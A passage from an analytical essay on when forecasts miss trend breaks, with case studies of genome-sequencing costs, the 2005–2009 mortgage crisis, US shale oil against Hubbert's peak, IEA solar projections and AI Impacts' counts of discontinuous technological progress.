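NHGRI's own forecast came very close. Its February 2004 call for proposals, *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing*, said that most researchers in the field expected the existing method to allow only a few more halvings of cost, to a realistic floor of perhaps $5 million. A genome then cost $10 million to $50 million. The agency thought that a different approach, which reads DNA while copying it, could cut costs 100-fold and might be in early commercial use within five years. It thought a 10,000-fold cut might take ten years.

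In October 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute awarded more than $38 million in grants to cut the cost of sequencing a genome to $100,000 within five years and eventually to $1,000 (NHGRI 2004). One recipient, 454 Life Sciences, launched the first of the new sequencing machines the following year. The cost fell from $108,000 in July 2009 to $70,000 that October, meeting the first target on time. It came close to the second target a little late, reaching about $1,250 in 2015.

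The agency was less sure how to reach the second target. Its programme director, Jeffery Schloss, told Genome Biology (2004) that reading DNA while copying it might bring the cost down to $100,000, but that the $1,000 genome would probably need another method, such as threading DNA through microscopic pores. In the end, the target was reached almost entirely through improved versions of the copying approach. In a later call for proposals, after the new machines had appeared, NHGRI described them only as "encouraging" and said that sequencing cheap enough for individual health care was still far away.

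Like the chip industry's figures, NHGRI's were targets backed by money. But its researchers already had a replacement for the old method working on a small scale, and still had to make it bigger and cheaper. The chip engineers had no replacement ready for the conventional transistor and were counting on further cuts to its voltage, though they could already calculate its leakage.

### Whether the limit gave the date

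If a trend is growing exponentially toward a limit, knowing roughly where the limit is can narrow down the date of the break considerably. In Borkar's projection, power grows by about 31% a year from 100 watts in 1999. It would reach the limit in 2000 if a desktop computer can get rid of at most 130 watts of heat, and in 2003 if it can get rid of 300, so more than doubling the limit delays the break by only three years. A forecaster in 1999 could have said with some confidence that clock speed, chip size and voltage would not all continue their old trends much beyond the early 2000s.

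Physics did not determine whether Intel would have to limit chip size or clock speed first. Intel initially made its chips smaller, as Borkar had recommended. The first Pentium 4, in 2000, measured 217 square millimetres and the 2004 version measured 112, which allowed clock speeds to keep rising for a few more years. Then leakage stopped the voltage from falling, and Intel stopped raising clock speeds. It could have continued for longer by spending more on cooling. IBM sold a 5.5-gigahertz mainframe processor in 2012 to customers who would pay for it.

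The limit made a break certain and showed roughly when it would come, but the exact year depended on what customers would pay for and what else Intel could sell them. The sequencing researchers were in a similar position with their $5 million floor. Their estimate was good, since the old method had reached $7.1 million when NHGRI's laboratories dropped it, but nobody could have predicted from it that the switch would come in 2008. To predict that, a forecaster had to follow the progress of the rival machines.

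## US house prices and mortgage losses, 2005 to 2009

In 2005, mortgage analysts could calculate what would happen to home loans if house prices fell, just as chip engineers could calculate what would happen to a processor if its voltage stopped falling. Several analysts' calculations were accurate, but they thought prices were very unlikely to fall.

In December 2005 analysts at one large bank wrote that "the risk of a national decline of home prices appears remote", because prices had not fallen year over year since at least 1972. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) collected this and many similar reports. Losses on mortgages had also been low. The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top rating, AAA, to 6,137 mortgage securities between 1978 and 2004, and only 0.07% of them defaulted. Of the securities it rated BBB, a much lower rating, only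 1.2% defaulted.

This record tracked average national prices without adjusting for inflation, so it hid some earlier falls. In real terms, American house prices had fallen several times, as analysts at another bank pointed out in November 2005. Prices had also fallen sharply in some regions while the national average kept rising, including by more than 20% in Massachusetts between 1988 and 1992. Optimists replied that every regional fall had come with a deep regional recession, and few economists expected a national recession.

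### Looser loans and hidden defaults

Meanwhile, mortgage lending had changed. By 2005 about a quarter of new home-purchase loans were subprime, meaning they went to riskier borrowers at higher interest rates. The share of subprime borrowers who owed at least 90% of their home's value or had a second mortgage rose from about 10% in 2000 to over half by 2006. Loans that combined such high debt with incomplete proof of income rose from almost none of subprime lending in 2001 to nearly 20% in late 2006.

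Some debts did not appear in the data. Gerardi and colleagues found that loans recorded at exactly 80% of a home's value defaulted more often than loans slightly above 80%, probably because many borrowers in the 80% group had an unreported second mortgage. In 2015 Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin compared loan records with other data and found that about one loan record in ten was wrong about either a second mortgage or whether the owner lived in the house.

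Lenders sold most subprime loans to banks, which packaged them into securities for investors. Many people blame this practice, called securitisation, for the crisis because a lender who sells a loan has less reason to check the borrower. But lenders had been selling mortgages to investors since the 1950s, as Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) point out in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, though on a smaller scale.

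Rising house prices kept the weaker loans from showing up as losses. Suppose someone buys a $200,000 house with a $190,000 loan and loses their job a year later. If the price has risen 10%, they can sell for $220,000, pay a 6% commission, repay the loan and keep about $17,000. If it has fallen 10%, a sale would leave them about $21,000 short, so they will probably default, and the lender will foreclose and take the house.

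Refinancing also made default rates look lower. A borrower who refinanced twice and then defaulted appeared in the industry's data as two successful loans and one failure. By April 2006 analysts could see how house prices affected missed payments by comparing cities. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88% since the loans were made, 2% of borrowers were behind on their payments, compared with 20% in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6%.

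Looser lending does not explain the crisis by itself. Of the subprime loans made between 1999 and 2004, 4.6% defaulted within a year. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to those loans, and it predicted about the same rate for loans made in 2005 and 2006, given their characteristics. The actual rate was 9.3%. In a comment on the paper, the economist Nicholas Souleles objected that the model included few combinations of risky features, so it may understate the effect of looser lending. Sudden jumps in monthly payments were not the main cause either. According to Foote and colleagues, 84% of borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 owed the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan.

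### Slicing a pool of mortgages

A bank that securitises mortgages puts them in a pool and divides the claims on it into slices, or tranches. If a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the lender recovers half of every loan that defaults, the pool should lose about 5% of its value. A junior slice absorbs losses up to 10% of the pool's value and earns more interest in return. The senior slice, the other 90%, loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

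If 100 borrowers each have a 10% chance of default, and their defaults are independent because they come from divorces, illnesses and lost jobs, the chance that more than 20 default is about one in 1,200. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that house prices rise, in which case each borrower has a 5% chance of default, and a 10% chance that prices fall, in which case each has a 55% chance. The average is still 10%, but the senior slice is far riskier because more than 20 defaults are much more likely.

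| | Independent defaults | Defaults that depend on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defaults | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss on the pool | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the senior slice loses money | 0.08% | 10% |
| Typical loss on the senior slice when it does | under 1% | about 19% |

Banks then bundled slices from different pools into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided those into slices too. Suppose a middle slice takes the losses between 7.5% and 10% of its pool. If borrowers default independently, it has a 4% chance of losing anything. A bank bundles 100 of these middle slices, each from a different pool, into a CDO whose senior slice is protected against the first 20% of losses. If losses in different pools are independent, the chance that more than 20 of the middle slices suffer losses is less than one in a million. But there is a 10% chance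 that prices fall everywhere and about 55 borrowers default in every pool, which would wipe out all 100 middle slices and make the CDO's senior slice worthless.

According to Foote and colleagues, investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage securities issued in 2006, but on about 90% of the AAA slices of CDOs, which banks had built from lower-rated mortgage securities. Mortgage pools often protected their AAA slices until losses reached at least 20% of the pool. If each foreclosure recovered half the loan, 40% of borrowers could lose their homes before the AAA investors lost anything.

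The analysts who valued CDOs estimated correlations from past market data, such as the price of insuring the middle slices against default, and those data included no national fall in house prices. Mortgage analysts, who modelled individual borrowers, understood the risk better. Those at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in prices would wipe out the BBB slices of subprime pools, while the bank was issuing and buying CDOs made of such slices.

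### Predicting foreclosures with the right house prices

To find out what analysts could have known, Gerardi and colleagues split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*p* × d*p*/d*t*

Here *f* is foreclosures, *p* is house prices and *t* is time. The first factor is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how quickly prices change. Analysts could have been wrong about either.

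To test the first factor, they fitted standard models to data available at the end of 2004, gave the models the house prices and economic conditions that actually followed, and compared the predicted defaults with the real ones.

The first dataset was the national loan data that most of the industry used, which had little from before 1999 and covered almost no falls in house prices. The model predicted that 9.3% of subprime loans made in 2005 would default within three years, up from 7.9% of those made in 2004. The actual increase was much larger than this predicted 18%.

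The second dataset came from Massachusetts property records, which followed each homeowner through any refinancing and went back to 1990, so they covered a housing bust. The table shows how much of the actual foreclosure rate among subprime buyers through 2007 the models could account for.

| Buyers from | Model fitted to 1990–2004 | Model fitted to 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | a little over half | about 85% |
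| 2005 | one-third | 63% |

The model fitted to the 2000–04 data did better, even though those data included no falling prices. Gerardi and colleagues attribute this mainly to its estimate of how risky subprime buyers were. In the 2000–04 data, subprime buyers were 5.5 times as likely to lose their homes as similar buyers with ordinary mortgages, compared with 3.4 times in the longer record. With the crisis years included, the figure was 7.3 times. The equation's shape also helped, because it implied that foreclosures would rise steeply once owners owed more than their homes were worth, although the data contained almost no such owners. Souleles noted that analysts could not have known in advance which shape would work.

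The models would therefore have predicted a large rise in foreclosures, though a smaller one than occurred. Gerardi and colleagues concede that an analyst who picked the version with the fewest defaults could have stayed calm.

### A 5% chance of a meltdown

The best evidence of what analysts expected is an August 2005 report by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. It assigned probabilities to five paths of house prices and projected the losses on a pool of subprime loans under each. The first row below combines the three most favourable paths.

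| House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5%, 8% or 11% a year | 80% | 1% to 6% |
| "Pessimistic": flat for three years, then 5% growth | 15% | 11.1% |
| "Meltdown": down 5% a year for three years, then 5% growth | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. By 2012 the projected loss on similar loans was about 22%, so Lehman's figure was too low but roughly the right size. JPMorgan's analysts also came close. The relationship they fitted in April 2006 implied that 35% of loans would be delinquent if prices fell 20%, and in 2008 39% were delinquent.

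Standard & Poor's underestimated how much falling house prices would increase mortgage losses. In September 2005 it calculated that a pool of mortgages would lose 5.8% if prices fell by 30% for half the homes and 10% for the rest. Analysts at one bank replied that their own estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. The economist Deborah Lucas suspected that the agency understood how prices affected each loan but had modelled the correlation between loans badly.

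Analysts were slow to accept that prices were falling. National prices were already declining by the third quarter of 2006, and figures showing this came out by the end of the year. JPMorgan's update that December reported "early stabilization signs". Its September 2007 update was titled "Near the bottom on HPA" (home price appreciation), and its November update began with "UGLY!" By May 2008 the same JPMorgan analysts expected prices to drop another 15% within a year.

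Lucas doubted that banks' research reports showed what investors believed, because banks use research to sell securities and were unlikely to publish a high probability of a crash. By 2004 investors were also accepting less than half the usual extra interest on risky debt, which Lucas saw as a sign that they knew the risk and chose to take it. Calomiris (2008) blamed a conflict of interest between the managers who bought these securities and the clients whose money they were investing.

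Many insiders lost their own money. Executives at Bear Stearns had invested in the two subprime funds that got the bank into trouble in June 2007, and Lehman's staff owned nearly a third of their company. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong later found that securitisation managers were no less likely than other people to buy houses at the peak. This suggests that many of them believed the optimistic forecasts, though they may also have been reckless with other people's money.

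### Whether anyone could have forecast the fall

Some people expected prices to fall. In 2005 the economist Robert Shiller, who was warning of a bubble, calculated that American house prices had risen less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion by betting against subprime mortgages, although he had never traded mortgages before. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini had noticed that real prices rose 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7% a year over the next five years. They concluded that prices would have to fall almost 40% to return to their trend. The growth rates alone imply a fall of only about 24%, so their forecast depended heavily on where they drew the trend line.

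Other pessimists compared prices with rents. If a house is an investment, its price *P* should be roughly

*P* = *R*/(*i* + *c* − *g*)

where *R* is the annual rent, *i* is the interest rate, *c* is the cost of taxes and upkeep, and *g* is the price growth that buyers expect. With *i* at 5% and *c* and *g* both at 3%, a house is worth 20 times its rent. If interest rates fall to 4%, it is worth 25 times its rent, and the higher price is justified for as long as rates stay low. But it is also worth 25 times its rent if interest rates stay at 5% and buyers come to expect growth of 4%. If they then lose that optimism, prices drop by 20%. A high ratio of prices to rents is therefore a reason to worry, but by itself it does not show which of these has happened.

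Economists disagreed during the boom about whether housing was in a bubble, according to Gerardi, Foote and Willen (2010) in *Reasonable People Did Disagree*. In the research they reviewed, a minority of economists warned of a bubble and most work took no firm position. Some economists had expected the worst bubbles in cities where zoning or geography limited building, but many of the largest price swings came in places that were building the most. Gerardi, Foote and Willen concluded that the optimistic forecasts of 2005 were wrong but "not ex ante unreasonable". Alford (2010), in *Fed Abandoned Its Duty in Pre-Crisis Housing Bubble Posture*, rejected this as a defence of the Federal Reserve.

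In 2012, Foote and colleagues compared bubbles to earthquakes, which scientists can explain but not predict. They argued that economists have no accepted theory of when bubbles start, so regulators should prepare for crashes instead of trying to forecast them.

The economist Dean Baker warned of a housing bubble in August 2002, almost four years before prices peaked. On the national Case–Shiller index, nominal prices stayed above their August 2002 level even at the bottom in 2012. Someone who delayed buying a house because of the warning would have been better off ignoring it, unless they waited years and bought near the bottom.

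But an investor in 2005 could have seen that 5% was too low without knowing when prices would fall. The calm record since 1972 contained no national boom on this scale, so it was poor evidence about what would follow one. Prices had fallen sharply in some regions of the United States and nationwide in other countries. The economist Jan Hatzius recalled in 2008 that most market analysts had known this history and still refused to believe that national prices could fall.

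Later research has not settled what drove prices. In 2020 Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Giovanni Violante attributed most of the boom and bust to changing beliefs about future demand for housing, and little of it to easier credit. Daniel Greenwald and Adam Guren replied that credit could explain between a third and just over half of the rise in prices relative to rents. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Guren and Timothy McQuade found that the cities with the largest booms also had the deepest busts and then the strongest recoveries. Some of the optimism was therefore justified in the long run, which makes it harder to claim that anyone could have predicted the fall from the trend alone.

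### A good model with a bad input

Weighted by their probabilities, Lehman's five scenarios give an expected loss of 3% to 7%. If the analysts had put the chance of a meltdown at 50% and scaled down the other probabilities to match, the same loss estimates would have given 10% to 12%, without a better model of how borrowers behave. The problem was the probabilities they assigned to the scenarios, as the title of Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* suggests.

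The estimated relationship between house prices and defaults held up fairly well, but the future prices that analysts fed into it were wrong. This is almost the opposite of the Lucas critique, in which the estimated relationship itself breaks down. Testing the model on past loans could not have revealed the mistake, because the past prices were correct.

House prices depended partly on mortgage lending itself. Easy lending probably helped push prices up, and foreclosures pushed them down by putting more homes on the market. No single lender was large enough to notice its own effect, so each could treat prices as given even though lenders were collectively moving them.

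Foote and colleagues recommend asking whether a bank could survive a 20% fall in house prices, however unlikely that seems. Answering this requires a good estimate of how losses depend on prices, but not a forecast of when prices will fall. Several banks already had such an estimate in 2005.

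## Oil and solar power since 2008: a missed break and breaks that never came

American oil forecasters of the mid-2000s made much the same mistake as the mortgage analysts. Their model, in which a country gradually uses up its oil, was reasonable, but they used a bad estimate of how much oil was available.

### Hubbert's bell curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, developed the model in the 1950s. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, began by explaining why US crude oil output could not keep growing at its earlier rate. Output had risen 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings from the 1903 level of 100 million barrels a year would bring annual output to about 100 billion barrels, two-thirds of all the oil Hubbert thought the country had ever held.

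Output is zero before the first well and zero again once the oil is gone. If *P* is yearly output and *Q* is all the oil produced so far, then *P* = d*Q*/d*t*, and over the whole life of the resource

∫ *P* d*t* = total recoverable oil

The amount of recoverable oil therefore fixes the area under the output curve, but not its shape. Hubbert drew the curves on a grid of rectangles, each standing for 25 billion barrels. With 150 billion barrels recoverable, the curve could cover six rectangles, and past production had already filled two.

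In later work Hubbert took the bell shape from the slope of a logistic curve, the kind Pearl and Reed had fitted to population, which puts the peak at the point when half the oil is gone. Americans had produced 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956. If the total were 150 billion, they would reach the halfway point after another 22.5 billion, which would take almost nine years at about 2.6 billion a year. If it were 200 billion, they would reach it after another 47.5 billion, which would take about sixteen years at about 3 billion a year. Hubbert's drawings gave similar dates, about 1965 and about 1970, so adding a third to the total delayed the peak by only five years.

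American oil output peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and then declined. This made Hubbert famous, though his best estimate of total recoverable oil, 150 billion barrels, implied a peak in 1965. His 1970 forecast assumed 200 billion barrels, in case his best estimate was too low, and the actual peak was still about 17% higher than that forecast's curve. His other forecasts were less accurate. He expected American natural gas output to peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970. It peaked at about 22 trillion in 1973, and EIA reports a record 39 trillion for 2025. He expected world oil output to peak around 2000, but it was higher in 2025 than in 2000.

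The national curve also combined states with quite different histories. Output peaked in Pennsylvania in 1891, in Ohio in 1896 and in West Virginia in 1900, according to Resilience's *Keeping Oil Production From Falling* (2014), but new regions kept the total rising until 1970. In Illinois, glacial debris covered most of the rock, and the first round of discoveries ran out within about five years. Output fell for 25 years. Explorers began using seismographs in 1937, and by 1940 the state had reached a second peak, considerably higher than the first.

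Hubbert described the Illinois case, so he knew that a new technique could reverse a decline. But his totals counted only oil "producible by methods now in use", which recovered about a third of what was underground. He expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak but not to change the date of the peak much, and he was right for the ten or fifteen years he was discussing. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* stresses that the forecast assumed the technology of the time, and that Hubbert never said the country was running out of oil.

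### Oil from shale

Oil forms in shale, a dense mudstone, and some of it seeps into more porous rock nearby, where drillers had always looked for it. Much of the rest stays in the shale because it can hardly move. A vertical well might pass through only 50 metres of shale. In horizontal drilling, the well turns and runs through the shale for two or three kilometres. In hydraulic fracturing, crews then pump in water and sand at a pressure that cracks the rock, and the sand props the cracks open so oil can reach the well.

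Geologists had known for decades that this oil existed, but it had counted as almost nothing in estimates of recoverable oil. (Hubbert did list about a trillion barrels in American "oil shale", mainly in Colorado. That is a different rock, which producers would have to heat to make oil, and it played no part in what followed.)

US oil output had fallen by about 2.5% a year since 1985. It reached a low of 4.95 million barrels a day in 2008 and rose in 2009 for the first time since 1991, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. By 2025 it was 13.7 million barrels a day, 43% above the 1970 peak. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports the same rate for the first half of 2026 and forecasts 13.8 million for the full year, including 6.8 million from the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico, more than the whole country produced in 2008.

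The yearly figures add up to about 198 billion barrels by the end of 2008, almost all of Hubbert's larger estimate of total production, so his curve was failing even before shale oil mattered. By the end of 2025 they add up to nearly 260 billion.

### What EIA expected

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* for 2005 projected that new deep-water fields in the Gulf of Mexico would raise output until 2009 and that the long decline would then resume. The table compares projections from three editions with the outcome.

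| Edition | Year projected | Projection (million barrels a day) | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2009 | 6.2 | 5.35 | +16% |
| 2006 | 2014 | 5.9 | 8.8 | −33% |
| 2012 | 2020 | 6.7 | 11.3 | −41% |
| 2005 | 2025 | 4.7 | 13.7 | −66% |

In 2009 the 2005 edition's forecast was too high, so anyone checking it then would have worried that it overestimated output, when it later proved too low. EIA had noticed the break by 2012, after three years of growth, but it still expected output to level off far too soon.

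The 2005 edition assumed that a barrel of oil would cost about $30 in 2025, or roughly $53 in 2025 money. The actual price in 2025 was $65, which is too small a difference to explain output nearly three times the forecast. Higher prices in the years between did matter, because oil at around $100 from 2011 to 2014 paid for a great deal of experimenting.

The same edition forecast that the United States would import 6.4 trillion cubic feet of liquefied natural gas in 2025. Companies built terminals to receive it, including one at Sabine Pass in Louisiana that opened in 2008. In 2016 the terminal's owner began exporting gas from it, and by 2025 the country was exporting more than 5 trillion cubic feet a year.

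### What was visible beforehand

Much of the relevant information was public by 2005. Mitchell Energy had been trying to get gas out of the Barnett Shale, near Fort Worth, Texas, since 1981. In the late 1990s its engineers found that a cheap mixture of mostly water and a little sand worked better than the thick gels they had been using. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 and added horizontal drilling. By 2005 the Barnett supplied nearly 3% of US gas.

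The federal government had helped. From 1976 it paid for test wells in the shales of the eastern states, and its laboratories worked on mapping underground cracks from the tiny tremors they cause. In 1980 Congress created a tax credit for gas that was hard to extract from rock. Between 2002 and 2005 the price of oil more than doubled.

Companies had already been drilling horizontal wells for oil in the Bakken formation at Elm Coulee, Montana, since 2000, and by 2006 the field was producing about 1% of the country's oil. In the terms of Castle and colleagues, the break driver was known at the forecast origin but missing from the forecasting model. The size of that driver was much harder to know. The US Geological Survey put the Bakken's recoverable oil at 151 million barrels in 1995 and at about 3.65 billion in 2008.

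Still, few people tried the method on oil, partly because oil is thicker than gas and its molecules are much larger than methane's. Many engineers thought oil would flow too slowly through pores far thinner than a hair to pay for the well, and only drilling could prove them wrong.

The other reason was the price of oil relative to gas. In 2005 a million British thermal units of energy sold for about $9 as gas and about $10 as oil, so a company that knew how to get gas from shale had little reason to risk drilling for oil. Shale gas then flooded the market, and by 2010 the same energy sold for a little over $4 as gas and nearly $14 as oil. Mark Papa, who ran the drilling company EOG Resources, had foreseen the glut and switched to oil early, and many other companies followed once gas prices fell. The success of shale gas thus gave drillers both the technique and the motive to produce shale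 oil, but a forecaster in 2005 could have seen only the technique, because gas prices had not yet fallen.

### Solar forecasts that kept levelling off

Solar power is the opposite case. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes scenarios for the coming decades in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra became known for a chart comparing the yearly solar additions projected in each edition with the actual ones. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest data but then projected roughly constant additions. The utilities' forecasts of the 1970s formed a similar fan on a chart, but they were too high, while the agency's were too low.

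The 2015 edition projected that yearly additions of all renewables, including wind and hydropower, would stop growing at 144 gigawatts (GW), according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). The 2018 edition projected that solar additions would fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, a projection that pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) set beside Hoekstra's chart. In 2025, the world added 605 GW of solar by the IEA's own count, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and 800 GW of all renewables, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

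| Edition and scenario | Projection | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW of solar installed in total by 2024 | Passed in early 2015; about 2,200 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2015, central | Additions of all renewables level off at 144 GW a year | 800 GW in 2025 |
| 2018, central | Solar additions fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, net zero by 2050 | Solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |
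| 2025, current and stated policies | Solar additions average 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

The range in the last row comes from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the 2026 edition kept its main scenarios much the same.

### The agency's reply

The agency says its scenarios are not forecasts. The stated-policies scenario shows only what would happen if governments carried out the policies they have firmly developed. The current-policies scenario includes only measures already in force or in law, which Evans says amounts to assuming that governments abandon all their other plans. In 2019 Brent Wanner, who worked on the agency's electricity modelling, defended the projections in the commentary *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* and argued that solar still depended on government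 support.

Like CDC's defence of its Ebola projections, this defence is partly fair, because governments did keep adding support, but it doesn't explain the whole gap.

Koomey found a contradiction in the scenarios. If policy had caused the rapid growth of the previous decade, keeping the same policies should have produced more growth, but in the outlooks it produced none. The Energy Watch Group, a German network of critics, complained in 2015 that solar had already reached the investment costs the agency assumed for 2025 to 2040. Those assumptions were about the technology, so the agency cannot attribute them to governments.

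The net-zero scenario works backward from a climate target rather than relying on stated policies. Yet solar additions in its 2022 version never exceeded 657 GW a year, as Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer pointed out in pv magazine. They had studied every edition from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, which suggests that the agency struggled specifically with fast-growing technologies. They are hardly neutral, since in their own modelling solar supplies 69% of the world's primary energy, and they expect additions of perhaps 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s.

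The agency also publishes real forecasts, and for years those were too low as well. In 2020 it expected the pandemic to cut solar additions from 109 GW to just over 90 GW, but it later counted about 135 GW. It then forecast 145 GW for 2021 and 162 GW for 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* (2021). Figures from the industry association SolarPower Europe imply about 244 GW for 2022. The association's count runs about 10% above the agency's, but that explains only part of the difference. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) found that the agency had raised its forecast of wind and solar additions for 2021 by nearly 40% within a year.

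### Why solar kept growing

Each time the total number of solar panels ever made doubles, the cost of a panel has fallen by 20% to 25%. If *Q* is cumulative production and *c* is the cost, with starting values *Q*₀ and *c*₀, then

*c* = *c*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*)

A fall of 20% per doubling makes *b* about 0.32, and 25% makes it about 0.42. Manufacturers learn to use less silicon, waste less of it and run bigger factories. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and the extra production lowers the cost again. The utilities had a similar loop until the 1970s.

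This makes it strange to project flat annual additions. The world had about 500 GW of solar at the end of 2018. If it then added 100 GW every year, the total would reach 1,500 GW after ten years. That is 1.6 doublings, so panels would cost 30% to 37% less. After twenty years they would cost 40% to 49% less than in 2018. The scenario therefore assumes that panels get steadily cheaper for two decades while annual demand doesn't grow.

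Growth in solar power could stop because panels in one region all produce at midday, so each new one earns less as their number grows, and because grids can take only so much power at once. Koomey suspected that the agency's model contained a cap of this sort. Such limits are real, but they did not justify having growth stop in the first year of every projection.

### The slowdown of 2026

Growth in annual solar additions may now have stopped. SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW of additions in 2025, but growth had slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The association expects additions to drop to 612 GW in 2026, which would be the first fall in over twenty years.

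That forecast assumed a 24% drop in China, which installs more than half the world's solar. The drop so far has been much steeper. China added 110.8 GW in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than a year earlier (*China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound*, 2026). The comparison exaggerates the fall, because developers had rushed to finish projects before June 2025, when new ones lost their guaranteed prices. Patel (2026), in *Chart*, gives China's total for 2025 as 315 GW, so about 75 GW was added in the last quarter. If China adds the same amount in the last quarter of 2026, its total for the year will be 41% lower than in 2025, and the world total will be nearer 550 GW than 612 GW.

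In October 2025 the IEA forecast almost 600 GW of new solar for that year and somewhat over 500 GW for 2026, and it was very close on the first figure. China's slump also supports its view that policy matters, at least for timing. It is less clear whether the slowdown is a trend break. In 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected a slight dip followed by a rebound to 688 GW in 2027, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026* (2025). The IEA's newest forecast is 3,600 GW from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year, which is again roughly level with the latest full-year figure.

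### Comparing the two errors

The EIA expected oil production to keep declining after drillers had found a way around the cause of the decline, while the IEA doubted that solar power would keep growing even though the cause of its growth was still present. Always extending the past trend would have worked for solar until 2025 but not for oil, and always expecting a limit would have failed for both.

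Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the solar projections among the best-known cases of predicting too early that growth would slow. It advises forecasters to understand the process that generates a trend. That is good advice for solar, but Hubbert understood the depletion of oil fields as well as anyone alive. His long-run forecast was wrong because his estimate of total recoverable oil assumed the methods of 1956, much as the IEA's scenarios assumed the policies of each edition's year. Hubbert and the IEA both stated these assumptions openly, but people later changed the methods and policies in ways that increased output.

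For oil, the useful number to watch was output from rock that the estimates treated as worthless. By 2006, that output had grown from almost nothing to 3% of the country's gas and 1% of its oil. For solar, it was the price of panels, just as it had been the price of electricity for the utilities. Panels were still getting cheaper in 2018, when the IEA projected that annual solar installations would fall to 90 GW.

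## How often trends break: counts across many technologies

Electricity demand, clock speeds and mortgage losses are famous trends because they broke. Few people write about trends that continued, so a collection of well-documented breaks can't show how common breaks are. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 trends break, and historians write about 80% of those but only 2% of the rest. They would cover 40 breaks and 19 continuations, and a reader would conclude that about two-thirds of trends break, when the true figure is 5%.

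To estimate how often trends break, researchers need to choose trends without looking at how each one turned out. Stock and Watson came close to doing this for economic data, and found instability in half of their 76 American series. It is harder to do for technology because nobody has a complete list of technology trends to sample from.

### Jumps measured in years

The best-known count for technology is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it exceeded ten years and large if it exceeded a hundred. It called a jump robust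 if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends (the study's main page counts 38). Ten events caused large robust jumps, and about a third of the trends had at least one. Five events caused moderate robust jumps. Another 48 events put some record at least ten years ahead of its trend, but those trends were too irregular for the jumps to mean much.

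One of the ten events was the atomic bomb. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as strong as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as strong. In 1945 the atomic bomb reached about 4,500 times the strength of TNT, a jump that AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress.

Another was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. John Alcock and Arthur Brown took about 16 hours in a converted bomber, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Grace thinks a forecaster watching the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. As with new COVID-19 variants, anyone could see the faster-growing part by looking at it separately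 from the total.

### What the jump count can and can't show

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers looked for jumps by collecting about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty. They also searched Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. They describe the resulting set as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and treat the frequencies they found as a loose upper bound.

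The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The SS *Great Eastern* (1858) weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years early if the size of Royal Navy ships is assumed to follow a linear or exponential trend. But those ships had been growing more like a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Builders did not launch a bigger ship for about forty years.

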